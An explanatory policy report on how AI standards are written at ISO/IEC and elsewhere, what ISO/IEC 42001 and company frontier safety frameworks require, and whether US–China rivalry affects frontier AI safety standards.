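# Does rivalry with China help or hinder safety standards for frontier AI?

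## How AI standards are written and who takes part

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, methods or terms for a product or activity. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, so that any port can stack and lift them, and the TCP/IP rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. Committees have so far written mostly about vocabulary, data quality and how organisations manage their AI work, and much less about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier safety standard would address the severe risks of those models: help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system.

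Governments and companies increasingly describe the writing of AI standards as a contest between China and the United States with its allies. How that contest affects frontier safety standards depends partly on who may draft and vote on them, how much opposition it takes to block a standard, and what makes anyone follow it once it is adopted.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Companies most often adopt a standard because the market demands it. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that industry ignores standards it finds useless, and they treat this as the main protection against bad ones. The argument fits standards that make products work together, because a firm that ignores the agreed size for shipping containers, for example, loses trade. It fits safety standards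 less well, because a developer that skips a safety test can still sell its model unless customers, insurers or partners ask for proof of the test.

Buyers sometimes ask for assurance that a supplier meets a standard. Information security standards are among the best sellers of the two main international standards organisations, and ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports widespread attention from industry and governments for ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Attention is weaker evidence of demand than sales or certificates, but it suggests that buyers may come to expect the same kind of assurance for AI as for information security.

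Procurement is more direct. A government department or a large company can make a standard a condition of purchase, and the contract then binds the supplier even where no statute does, though this only affects firms that want the contract. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) groups procurement rules with tax policy and research grants under the government's "power of the purse", which relies on incentives rather than legal commands.

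Law is the strongest route, and the European Union (EU) is the clearest example. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to supply the detail. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A company may prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the case itself, so few firms can realistically ignore such a standard.

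Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, member states that regulate a product should generally base their rules on an international standard where a suitable one exists. A standard adopted by an international committee can therefore shape national rules in countries that took little part in writing it. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how a country could abuse this by steering its own domestic standard through a weak international body and then requiring it at home as an "international" one.

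### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The ISO/IEC Directives set the rules for its work. ISO (2026) announced that a single edition would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 rules from 5 October 2026, and the procedure below follows that edition.

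Each national body decides how far to take part in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote and contribute to meetings. An observer, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment. In joint committees such as SC 42, every country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. National bodies that belong to neither group can still vote on the last two drafts of a standard.

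Suppose that the British national body wants an international standard for testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. These are the steps its document would go through, with the thresholds that ISO/IEC (2026) set for each:

| Stage | Document | Who decides | What approval takes | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus a promise of experts from at least five of them (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members) | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
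| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus, without a formal vote | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | The chair, after comments from members | Consensus; in doubt, two-thirds of P-members voting may suffice | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
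| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC offices | No vote | Up to 6 weeks for corrections |

Abstentions do not count in any of these votes. A vote against a proposal counts only if the national body gives a reason, and a vote against an enquiry or final draft counts only if the body also submits technical comments.

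At the proposal stage, commitments to send experts may be harder to get than votes. Few countries have people who have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a proposal that wins the required two-thirds vote can still fail because too few supporters will send anyone. If a committee can document that only a very small number of P-members have the knowledge, the Directives allow it to ask for permission to go ahead with fewer members sending experts.

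The working group then writes the text. P-members appoint its experts, but those experts act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent their country. In practice they are only partly independent, because the rules recommend that they keep in close contact with the national body that sent them, and an employer usually pays for their time. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that the people who produce early drafts often have an outsized influence on the final standard.

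Members give their national positions when they comment on the committee draft. The committee must respond to every comment, and the chair judges whether consensus exists. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It need not be unanimous. A country that keeps objecting has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but it has no veto, and the committee's leadership may record the objection and proceed. The chair's judgement is therefore important, although the chair has no vote and must set national loyalties aside.

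If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee can prepare a final draft for one more vote, when nobody may alter the technical content. If the final draft fails, the committee can revise it, cancel the project, or publish it as a Technical Specification, a lesser document for subjects still under development.

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, and drafting takes most of the rest. A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, after which ISO or IEC cancels it automatically. For ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 set up an advisory group in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October, according to the committee's history (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The standard came out in December 2023, more than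 four years after the advisory group began.

### How other standards bodies differ

In ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, while the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G, relies on company engineers. Regional standards bodies from Europe, North America and Asia, including China's, sponsor 3GPP, but the firms that build networks and phones send most of the participants and make most of the proposals. The engineers work by consensus. A company's influence depends largely on how many good engineers it can spare, and a government that wants influence has to work mostly through its firms.

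The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies also take part. Sheehan and Feldgoise report frequent complaints that its procedures let geopolitics drive decisions, and that many companies have stopped attending its meetings or following its standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) concludes for similar reasons that ISO and IEC are more promising venues for AI standards. The paper also expresses reservations about the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that writes AI standards, because a disproportionate share of its participants come from the United States.

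In Europe, CEN and CENELEC bring together national bodies much as ISO and IEC do, but they do part of their work at the European Commission's request, to support EU law. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards for the AI Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that only one of the main drafts, on quality management, had completed its public enquiry by early 2026. To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided to let six of the most delayed drafts go directly to publication after a positive enquiry vote, aiming for completion in the fourth quarter of 2026. These drafts concern high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. For general-purpose models, including the most capable, the EU has so far relied on a code of practice from July 2025.

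The European and international tracks also overlap. SC 42 and JTC 21 cooperate under a standing agreement between ISO and CEN. Some supporting drafts for the AI Act, such as one on how AI systems log their activity, are joint ISO/IEC and European texts. The American and Chinese national bodies can therefore both vote on a document that may help companies comply with European law.

China's system is state-led. A government agency, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), oversees national technical committees in which companies, universities and research institutes do much of the drafting. The most important committee for AI safety is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). Some national standards are mandatory, and regulators can give recommended ones legal force by including them in their rules. The system can also draw on international standards. A 2021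 government outline called for 85 percent alignment between domestic and international standards, a goal that Sheehan and Feldgoise considered unrealistic for the foreseeable future.

### The main actors in AI

SC 42 is the most established international committee for AI standards, and the United States and China are both P-members. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, runs its secretariat. Under the Directives, only a national body that takes an active part can do this job. In 2024, SAC supplied the convenor, or head, of one of SC 42's five main working groups, and the other four came from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan. Both countries are also P-members of the parent committee, according to the ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) list for its May 2026 plenary.

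ISO lists Wael Diab, an American who has led SC 42 since its founding, as its chair until the end of 2027. The rules now limit a person to nine years in total as chair of the same committee, so someone else should take over then. ANSI will nominate the successor, whom JTC 1 must approve by a two-thirds vote of its P-members. The new Directives encourage a secretariat to consider candidates from other countries.

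China and the United States prepare their votes differently. SAC answers to the Chinese government. An industry-based group, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, administers the US advisory group for JTC 1, according to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025). American companies therefore have considerable influence over the US position, and the US government cannot simply dictate it.

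The US government influences AI standards largely through technical work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that companies can use without waiting for an international committee. In 2024 NIST listed subjects it considered ready for standards, including testing and evaluation methods and incident response plans. It said techniques for interpreting how a model reaches its outputs needed more scientific groundwork. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took over from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and tests advanced models.

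Britain, Japan, Singapore, Canada and other countries have their own AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and develop test methods. Because these institutes hold much of the public sector's direct experience with frontier systems, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* urges them to do more in standard-setting. It notes that their involvement was still fairly limited in 2024. None of them has a vote in SC 42, and ISO does not list any of them among the committee's official partner organisations, which include the OECD, the European Commission and the Partnership on AI. Institute staff can still join a working group if their national body appoints them.

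A frontier safety standard needs people who understand the most capable models, a text that enough countries or companies will accept, and a customer or regulator who gives developers a reason to follow it. Rivalry between the United States and China could change how many people work on such standards, what they write, how fast they agree, and who follows them.

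## What existing AI standards ask of a frontier developer

A frontier developer that wants outside certification of its AI work will usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001. This management system standard sets out how an organisation must run a process, but not what its product must achieve. ISO/IEC (2023) wrote it for any organisation that provides or uses AI, "regardless of size, type and nature", so a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models work from the same standard.

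### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), which sets out a company's duties roughly in the order it would meet them. The company first decides which of its activities the management system covers. Top management then adopts an AI policy, provides the money and staff, and makes someone responsible for keeping to the standard and reporting on how the management system performs.

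Next, the company must write its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. It identifies the risks of its AI systems, estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and society, judges how likely they are where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. A separate impact assessment covers how a system could affect people and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. The company must document this assessment but decides who outside the company can see it.

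An annex lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. They include recording where training data came from, logging events while a system is in use, planning how to tell users about incidents, and giving staff a way to raise concerns. No control is compulsory in itself, but the company must compare its own measures with the list and justify in writing any control it leaves out. Designated managers then approve the risk management plan and accept whatever risk remains. At planned intervals, the company audits itself and top management reviews the results.

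Parts of the existing standards could matter a good deal for safety. For example, the guidance on staff concerns recommends anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals, which would help an engineer who thinks a release is dangerous.

### What a certificate proves

Certification adds an outside auditor. In *ISO 42001 explained*, DQS, which sells such audits, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) issued a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with rules for certification bodies. Some prominent certificates are older than those rules, including those announced by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in November 2024 and by Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, in January 2025.

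A certificate applies only to the activities that the company put in scope. AWS's certificate covers four named services, and its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Anthropic describes its own certificate as independent validation that it has a framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. This is a fair description, since auditors check that a process exists and that the company follows it. They do not measure how dangerous a model is, and a company can pass its audit after a risky release if the right managers approved the risk according to its process.

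### Guidance on risk and impact

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes", so companies have to find the detail elsewhere. ISO 31000, from 2018, covers all kinds of risk in any organisation. Under its process, an organisation sets the context and criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats those that need it. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so risk is judged relative to the organisation's own goals. Product safety standards define risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of harm.

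ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI. Its guidance includes reviewing public information on comparable systems and considering how several risks might combine (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, 2025). Europe adopted the text unchanged as BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894* (2024) and its equivalents in other countries. ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It covers the models inside a system, where people will use it, whom it may affect, and the harm that failures or foreseeable misuse could cause.

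The American counterpart is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which groups its recommendations under four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context and possible impacts), Measure (testing and monitoring) and Manage (decisions about what to do). NIST compared the framework with the final draft of 42001 and found a match for nearly every item. The framework is more direct than 42001 about release, because it calls for an explicit decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. It also expects the developer to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, but the developer sets that tolerance itself, just as it sets its own risk criteria under 42001.

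### A model that helps with a cyberattack

Suppose that a developer is preparing to release a new model. Its testers find that a person with little training can use the model to break into a company network that they could not have entered alone. Such a finding would normally count as a significant change, and 42001 then requires a new risk assessment. The developer would go through these steps:

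| Step | What 42001 requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Estimate the consequences and the level of risk, and compare them with the company's criteria | How to measure the risk, and how much is too much |
| Impact assessment | Assess and document harm to people and society from foreseeable misuse | Who outside the company sees the result |
| Treatment | Choose safeguards, check them against the 38 controls, and justify omissions | Which safeguards to use, such as filters or limits on access |
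| Acceptance | Obtain management approval for the plan and the remaining risk | Which managers approve, and what they accept |
| Release | Write a deployment plan and meet the release requirements | What those requirements are, and which tests the model must pass |
| Follow-up | Monitor the safeguards, revise any that fail, and audit the process | What to monitor, and how often |

Two developers that found the same hacking ability in their models could respond very differently and both conform to 42001, provided they followed their own criteria and kept the records. One might hold its model back until its filters stop most attacks in testing. The other might release its model at once under a usage policy that forbids hacking, after its managers have accepted the risk. An auditor could object if the second developer had ignored its criteria, and might well ask why a serious finding led to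 such a weak safeguard. But the auditor could not object that the model exceeded a set level of hacking ability, because 42001 contains no capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

42001 also does not ensure that anyone looks for the problem. It requires the developer to plan its evaluations and set criteria for them, but it prescribes no test of hacking ability. The example metric in BIS's text is the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one measure of how well a system sorts things into categories. That score is useful for evaluating a spam filter, but it does not measure whether a model can plan an intrusion. The AI-specific security threats in the same guidance, such as data poisoning and model theft, are attacks on an AI system, whereas the danger in the hacking example is that someone uses an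 AI system to carry out an attack.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no threshold for hacking ability, but it could help enforce one set by a regulator or a large customer. The standard requires a company's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including laws and contracts. A certified developer would therefore have to build the threshold into its management system, and auditors would have a definite requirement to check.

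### Where the thresholds are now

Developers have written most of the existing thresholds themselves, in published safety frameworks that describe how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to produce such frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the evaluation group that first proposed the frameworks, counted twelve published by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

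In the cyberattack example, a framework of this kind would add the missing threshold. OpenAI's framework has two. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and safeguards must then be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. OpenAI still sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the safeguards, but outsiders can read the commitment in advance and compare it with what the company does.

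European and American lawmakers have started to build on these documents. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Nannini and colleagues explain that this category covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and any others that the Commission designates. These duties are separate from the rules for high-risk systems, whose supporting standards are running late. A developer can show compliance by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

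California's Senate Bill 53 similarly obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it must cover models the company uses only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

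The EU code and the California law both give some legal weight to the thresholds companies set for themselves, without specifying the level. A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises may also encourage them to promise less. The EU code guards against this better than the California law because it requires thresholds to be measurable.

### How the company frameworks compare with risk standards

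Ziosi and colleagues, led from Oxford University, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related safety standards. They chose these five frameworks because they were among the most established. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of it. They read the frameworks closely, stage by stage, and did not score them.

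The comparison found that the companies' frameworks contained measures that the standards rarely mention, such as stress tests by outsiders, early warning signs that trigger deeper testing, and staged releases. The standards were better on the reasoning that connects a test result to a decision. They require an organisation to define risk, justify its criteria, and express the outcome as likelihood and severity. The companies seldom explained why they had set a threshold where they did, or how a test score translated into a chance of real harm. No company framework in the comparison came close to the precision of aviation, where the benchmark is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

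Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI measured these weaknesses by scoring all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from AI practice and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

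Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. Their measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which 42001 already requires, so wider use of the existing standard could fix at least that gap.

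These scores depend on the benchmark, a risk management framework that SaferAI staff had helped to write. A stricter or looser one would have changed all the figures. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' written commitments, which may be more or less than what the companies do. SaferAI staff took part in the Oxford-led comparison too, so the two studies are not fully independent. The finding that companies' frameworks rarely state a tolerable level of risk is more reliable than any single percentage, because both studies reached it and anyone can check it in the published documents.

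### Reasons for the gap that do not involve China

International standards lack frontier safety content, and the company frameworks that include it are uneven. The research offers several explanations for this that are more ordinary than geopolitics.

One problem is timing. SC 42 approved the project plan for 42001 in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots widely known. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the committee wrote both 42001 and 23894 mainly for narrow AI, systems with one particular job. Both standards ask a company to begin with the intended use of its system. That works for software that reads X-rays, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, many of them chosen by other firms that build on it, so this usual first step of risk management becomes very hard. ISO reviews its standards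 only every five years, so a standard that was already out of date when it was published can remain so for some time.

Measuring risk is a deeper problem. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Regulators can use such limits because engineers can estimate these risks. Frontier AI developers, according to the same paper, use capability as a stand-in for risk. A test may show that a model can help with an intrusion, but the harm also depends on who wants to attack, how well the targets defend themselves, and what other tools are available. Some companies avoid this difficulty by measuring only the extra risk compared with a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If every company does this, the total risk can keep rising while each new model appears to add very little.

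The paper reviewed the literature for each stage of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a clash with established risk management, and a failure to apply what people already agree on. It does not claim to list every problem or to offer solutions. It lists seven problems under scope and objectives, and attributes three to a clash with traditional methods and four to poor application. In this area, at least, much of the difficulty is getting organisations to do things that few experts dispute, such as working out before release how people might misuse a model.

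SaferAI's results also suggest that immature science is holding companies back. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would score 75 percent on governance, where companies can borrow from other industries, but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, where they often have to invent the methods. A standards committee would face the same difficulty if it tried to write a required test for hacking ability.

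Commercial interest also plays a part, because vague wording leaves a company free to change its mind. That may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but it is also convenient when a rival is about to launch. The twelve companies disagree on basics. Amazon sets one threshold for each type of risk, OpenAI sets two and Microsoft uses four levels. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, while Meta's is limited to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological risks. None of the twelve is Chinese, so disputes between Chinese and Western delegates cannot explain these differences. Chinese institutions have published their own frontier risk documents, which belong in any comparison, but the shortage of settled methods would remain even if the rivalry ended.

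Rivalry could still have an effect, by drawing more experts into measurement research or by making a difficult agreement harder to reach. But anyone who blames rivalry for a weak or late standard has to show that it made the standard weaker or later than immature science, slow procedures and commercial caution would have made it anyway.

### Four tests for the effects of rivalry

A change in how countries write standards can help in one respect and do harm in another, so judging the effects of rivalry takes more than one test. The four main ones are the standards' content, how quickly they are written, their reach and their actual use.

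A standard passes this report's test of content if it includes something specific about severe risks, such as a capability threshold, a required test, a minimum safeguard or a condition for stopping. ISO/IEC 42001 has merits as a management tool but fails this test. More delegates, meetings and published standards count as progress here only if they lead to provisions of this kind.

Speed is the time from the first proposal to a finished standard, judged against the pace of the technology. 42001 was published just over three years after its project plan was approved. Company frameworks have developed much faster. The first appeared in September 2023, and there were twelve by the end of 2025. But a company can also weaken its framework quickly, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that appeared to reduce earlier commitments without a clear justification. A fast process therefore meets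 this criterion only if the result lasts long enough for others to rely on it.

A standard's reach is the range of countries and developers it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 has wide reach. India has adopted it, and so has Europe, where CEN's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) became a Slovenian national standard in May 2026. A company framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the EU code binds only its signatories. Reach matters more for frontier safety than for most subjects because a dangerous model can do harm far outside the country that regulates its developer.

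Whether developers actually use a standard is the hardest thing to observe. Certificates and signatures are easy to count, but they show only that a company has accepted a document. Better evidence would be that a developer ran a test, added a safeguard or delayed a release because a standard required it, or paid a penalty for doing none of these.

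## Why governments treat AI standards as a contest

Officials and analysts usually give four reasons for a country to write a standard itself: its companies can collect patent royalties, get a head start, and sell abroad more easily, and its political values end up in other people's products. The arguments about royalties and head starts draw heavily on telecommunications and apply unevenly to standards for how AI developers manage risk or test models.

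### What a country gains by writing the standard

Royalties come from standard-essential patents. If a phone standard requires a patented way of encoding a signal, anyone who makes a compliant phone needs the patent owner's permission and usually has to pay for it. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin note in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that these fees make up a substantial share of revenue for some telecommunications firms. China was at first on the paying side, and the more it produced to foreign standards, the more it owed foreign patent holders, a position known as the "patent trap".

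Zhu and colleagues expect these patents to matter in AI as they do in 5G. They may be right about standards for how AI systems connect to each other. The patents seem unlikely to matter for ISO/IEC 42001, because nobody needs a licence to write an AI policy, assess a risk or hold an internal audit. The same is probably true of most frontier safety standards. A committee could require a patented method, such as one for watermarking AI output, but a capability threshold describes a result and how to respond to it, which leaves little to patent. A government seeking royalties would gain more from working on telecommunications standards.

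A head start is more plausible. A company whose practice becomes the standard has less to change than its rivals, and Zhu and colleagues note that leading Chinese AI firms save on compliance when a voluntary standard they drafted becomes compulsory. A frontier developer would save in the same way if a committee adopted the tests it already runs. But this would benefit the developer more than its country. American companies' safety frameworks also differ too much for the United States to have a single practice to promote.

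The export argument fits safety standards best. Zhu (2024) explains in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* that products often have to meet a standard before they can enter a market, which gives an edge to the country that leads in writing it. If regulators in several countries required the same test of a model's hacking ability, developers whose models had already passed could sell them there at once. However, a shared international standard also lowers barriers for foreign competitors that meet it. One side gains at the other's expense only if the requirements suit its products better, or if the world splits between two standards.

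Political values are easiest to find in rules on content. TC260's 2024 security standard for generative AI lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks in training data and outputs, according to Zhu. Zhu and colleagues doubt that China has the will or the ability to push that standard abroad, though they think it could keep American and Chinese products out of each other's markets.

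Values can also spread without any standard. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen-3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government. The developers started from a model that already had these tendencies, so no committee had to approve them.

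There is a lot of room for politics in a list of harmful content, but little in a management standard that lets each company choose its own risk criteria or in a test of whether a model can break into a network. American politics enters AI documents too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, according to the annotated excerpts in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS.

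### How the contest entered official documents

Chinese leaders described standards as a strategic matter well before the current AI boom. In a 2014 speech, Xi Jinping said that China should help lay the foundations of the new economy and so shape its "competition rules". Exovera, a subsidiary of a US defence contractor, cites the speech in *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), a study that Congress ordered through NIST. In 2018 a Chinese government institute applied the idea to AI in a white paper. According to Zhu, the paper described a "window of opportunity", because international work on AI standards had barely begun and a country that moved quickly could still lead it.

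The State Council's national standardization outline of October 2021 is less combative than its reputation suggests. SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), a translation by an EU-backed project in Beijing, covers food cold chains, garbage sorting and care for the elderly. It briefly mentions artificial intelligence, alongside quantum information and biotechnology, as a field for standards research. The State Council does want standards to raise "national comprehensive competitiveness". It promises rewards for important technical standards and closer cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It also wants China to move from quantity to quality, and to cut the average time for writing a national standard to less than 18 months.

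The outline's best-known target, in SESEC's translation, is for China to convert 85 percent of international standards into domestic ones. This suggests that China wants to adopt foreign standards as well as export its own. Zhu and colleagues consider the figure close to meaningless because officials can easily manipulate what counts as alignment. The choice of translation also affects how much control the state appears to want. By 2035 the system should be "government-led" in SESEC's version, but "government-guided" in the *National Standardization Development Outline* translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

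China's AI plans are more explicit about influence abroad. Zhu and colleagues collected 38 Chinese policy documents on AI standardisation, up to October 2024, and coded the goals in each. Nineteen mentioned internationalisation, 18 mentioned a larger role for companies and markets, and 11 proposed using the Belt and Road Initiative. One document refers to strengthening China's "discursive power" in ISO, IEC and ITU.

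The 19 documents do not necessarily all express rivalry. The researchers' category includes exporting Chinese standards, but also aligning them with international ones and making it easier for foreign firms to help write them. They also counted a passing mention the same as a central aim.

China's most recent plan, from July 2025, uses the language of cooperation. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) reports that it supports dialogue among national standards bodies and the use of ISO, IEC and ITU. This could be sincere and still serve China's interests. A government courting developing countries has good reason to favour bodies where those countries' votes count as much as America's.

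In May 2023, the Biden administration published a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies, the first of its kind. According to Zhu and colleagues, the strategy treated standards as a security matter while still supporting the traditional approach, in which experts lead the work. Analysts at a Chinese government think tank were more struck by the federal money and the closer coordination between agencies, and concluded that the United States had adopted a "high-intensity government intervention model". American observers often describe China's system in much the same way. Each government can then cite the other's planning to justify more of its own, even if both are exaggerating.

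The 2025 AI Action Plan describes the contest in its opening lines: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". This reverses the usual argument by treating standards as a result of market share. It refers mainly to de facto standards, the practices that everyone copies because a popular product uses them, which a country could set without taking part in standards committees.

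A later passage, headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", does cover formal bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and ITU, but it does not name ISO or IEC. The administration complains that many of these bodies' efforts promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes its recommendation that the United States use its position in standard-setting bodies to support approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Michael Depp, one of the CNAS commentators, sees little new policy here, noting that the United States has long been sceptical of binding UN rules on AI and has proposed vague codes of its own.

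The complaint about burdensome regulation has nothing to do with China. It could apply even to a standard written entirely by Americans, such as one requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability. American resistance to a strict safety text is therefore not, by itself, evidence that rivalry has weakened the text.

### The case for competing

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue forcefully for treating AI governance as a contest. They say countries are still deciding how to regulate AI, so early choices could last. Since 2023, China has offered several initiatives, including a capacity-building plan, and has presented itself to developing countries as a partner that cares about development and inclusion. The United States, wary of multilateral forums, has left much of this outreach unchallenged.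 Meanwhile, cheap Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are spreading quickly and could make Chinese practice the norm before formal standards are set.

The economic argument is that the rules a country adopts determine which foreign developers have to adapt. Chinese rules restrict training data and model outputs, and require registration and review before launch. If a government in Southeast Asia copied those rules, a Chinese developer would already have the staff and paperwork from its home market, while an American developer would have to pay for a new process and might have to choose between filtering political answers and leaving the country. Wong and Fedasiuk expect American firms to face such costs, friction and political dilemmas if Beijing's approach continues to spread.

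They also argue that in China, model safety has so far meant above all the security of the regime. They cite a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. The benchmark tests models on "sensitive politics" such as territorial sovereignty. If other countries adopted such a benchmark as a neutral measure of safety, a model could lose marks for an accurate answer about Taiwan.

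Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may be more performance than substance, but they think Beijing would still gain diplomatically and that the United States, if absent, could not protect its interests. They want Washington to join multilateral frameworks and shape them, instead of rejecting every international measure as a limit on American sovereignty. Their position is in tension with official US policy, which treats many multilateral bodies with suspicion.

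Their argument is persuasive about the disadvantages of absence, but its predictions depend on other governments copying Chinese rules, and the evidence for that is weaker. China has signed many agreements on standards with Belt and Road countries, but Zhu and colleagues judge that these have had little practical effect so far. Sheehan and Feldgoise quote Chinese standards experts who say that these memorandums have "no substance", and they found few documented cases of Chinese companies locking a country into their standards beyond a handful of railway projects. Cheap AI models may spread Chinese practice more effectively than those agreements did, but through the market, where a better text from ISO would have limited effect.

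The argument is also mainly about trade and political values. Even if it is right about both, it doesn't show whether competition would produce a better test for dangerous capabilities.

### Why others consider the threat overstated

Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that the Chinese government would like to manipulate standards, but doubt that it often tries or succeeds. They read the comments that 15 US private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations, sent to NIST in 2021 about Chinese participation in standards work. Only one organisation described a case of undue influence, and two more said the concern existed. American standards professionals told them privately that Chinese participants usually keep to the rules and that their proposals range from very good to very weak.

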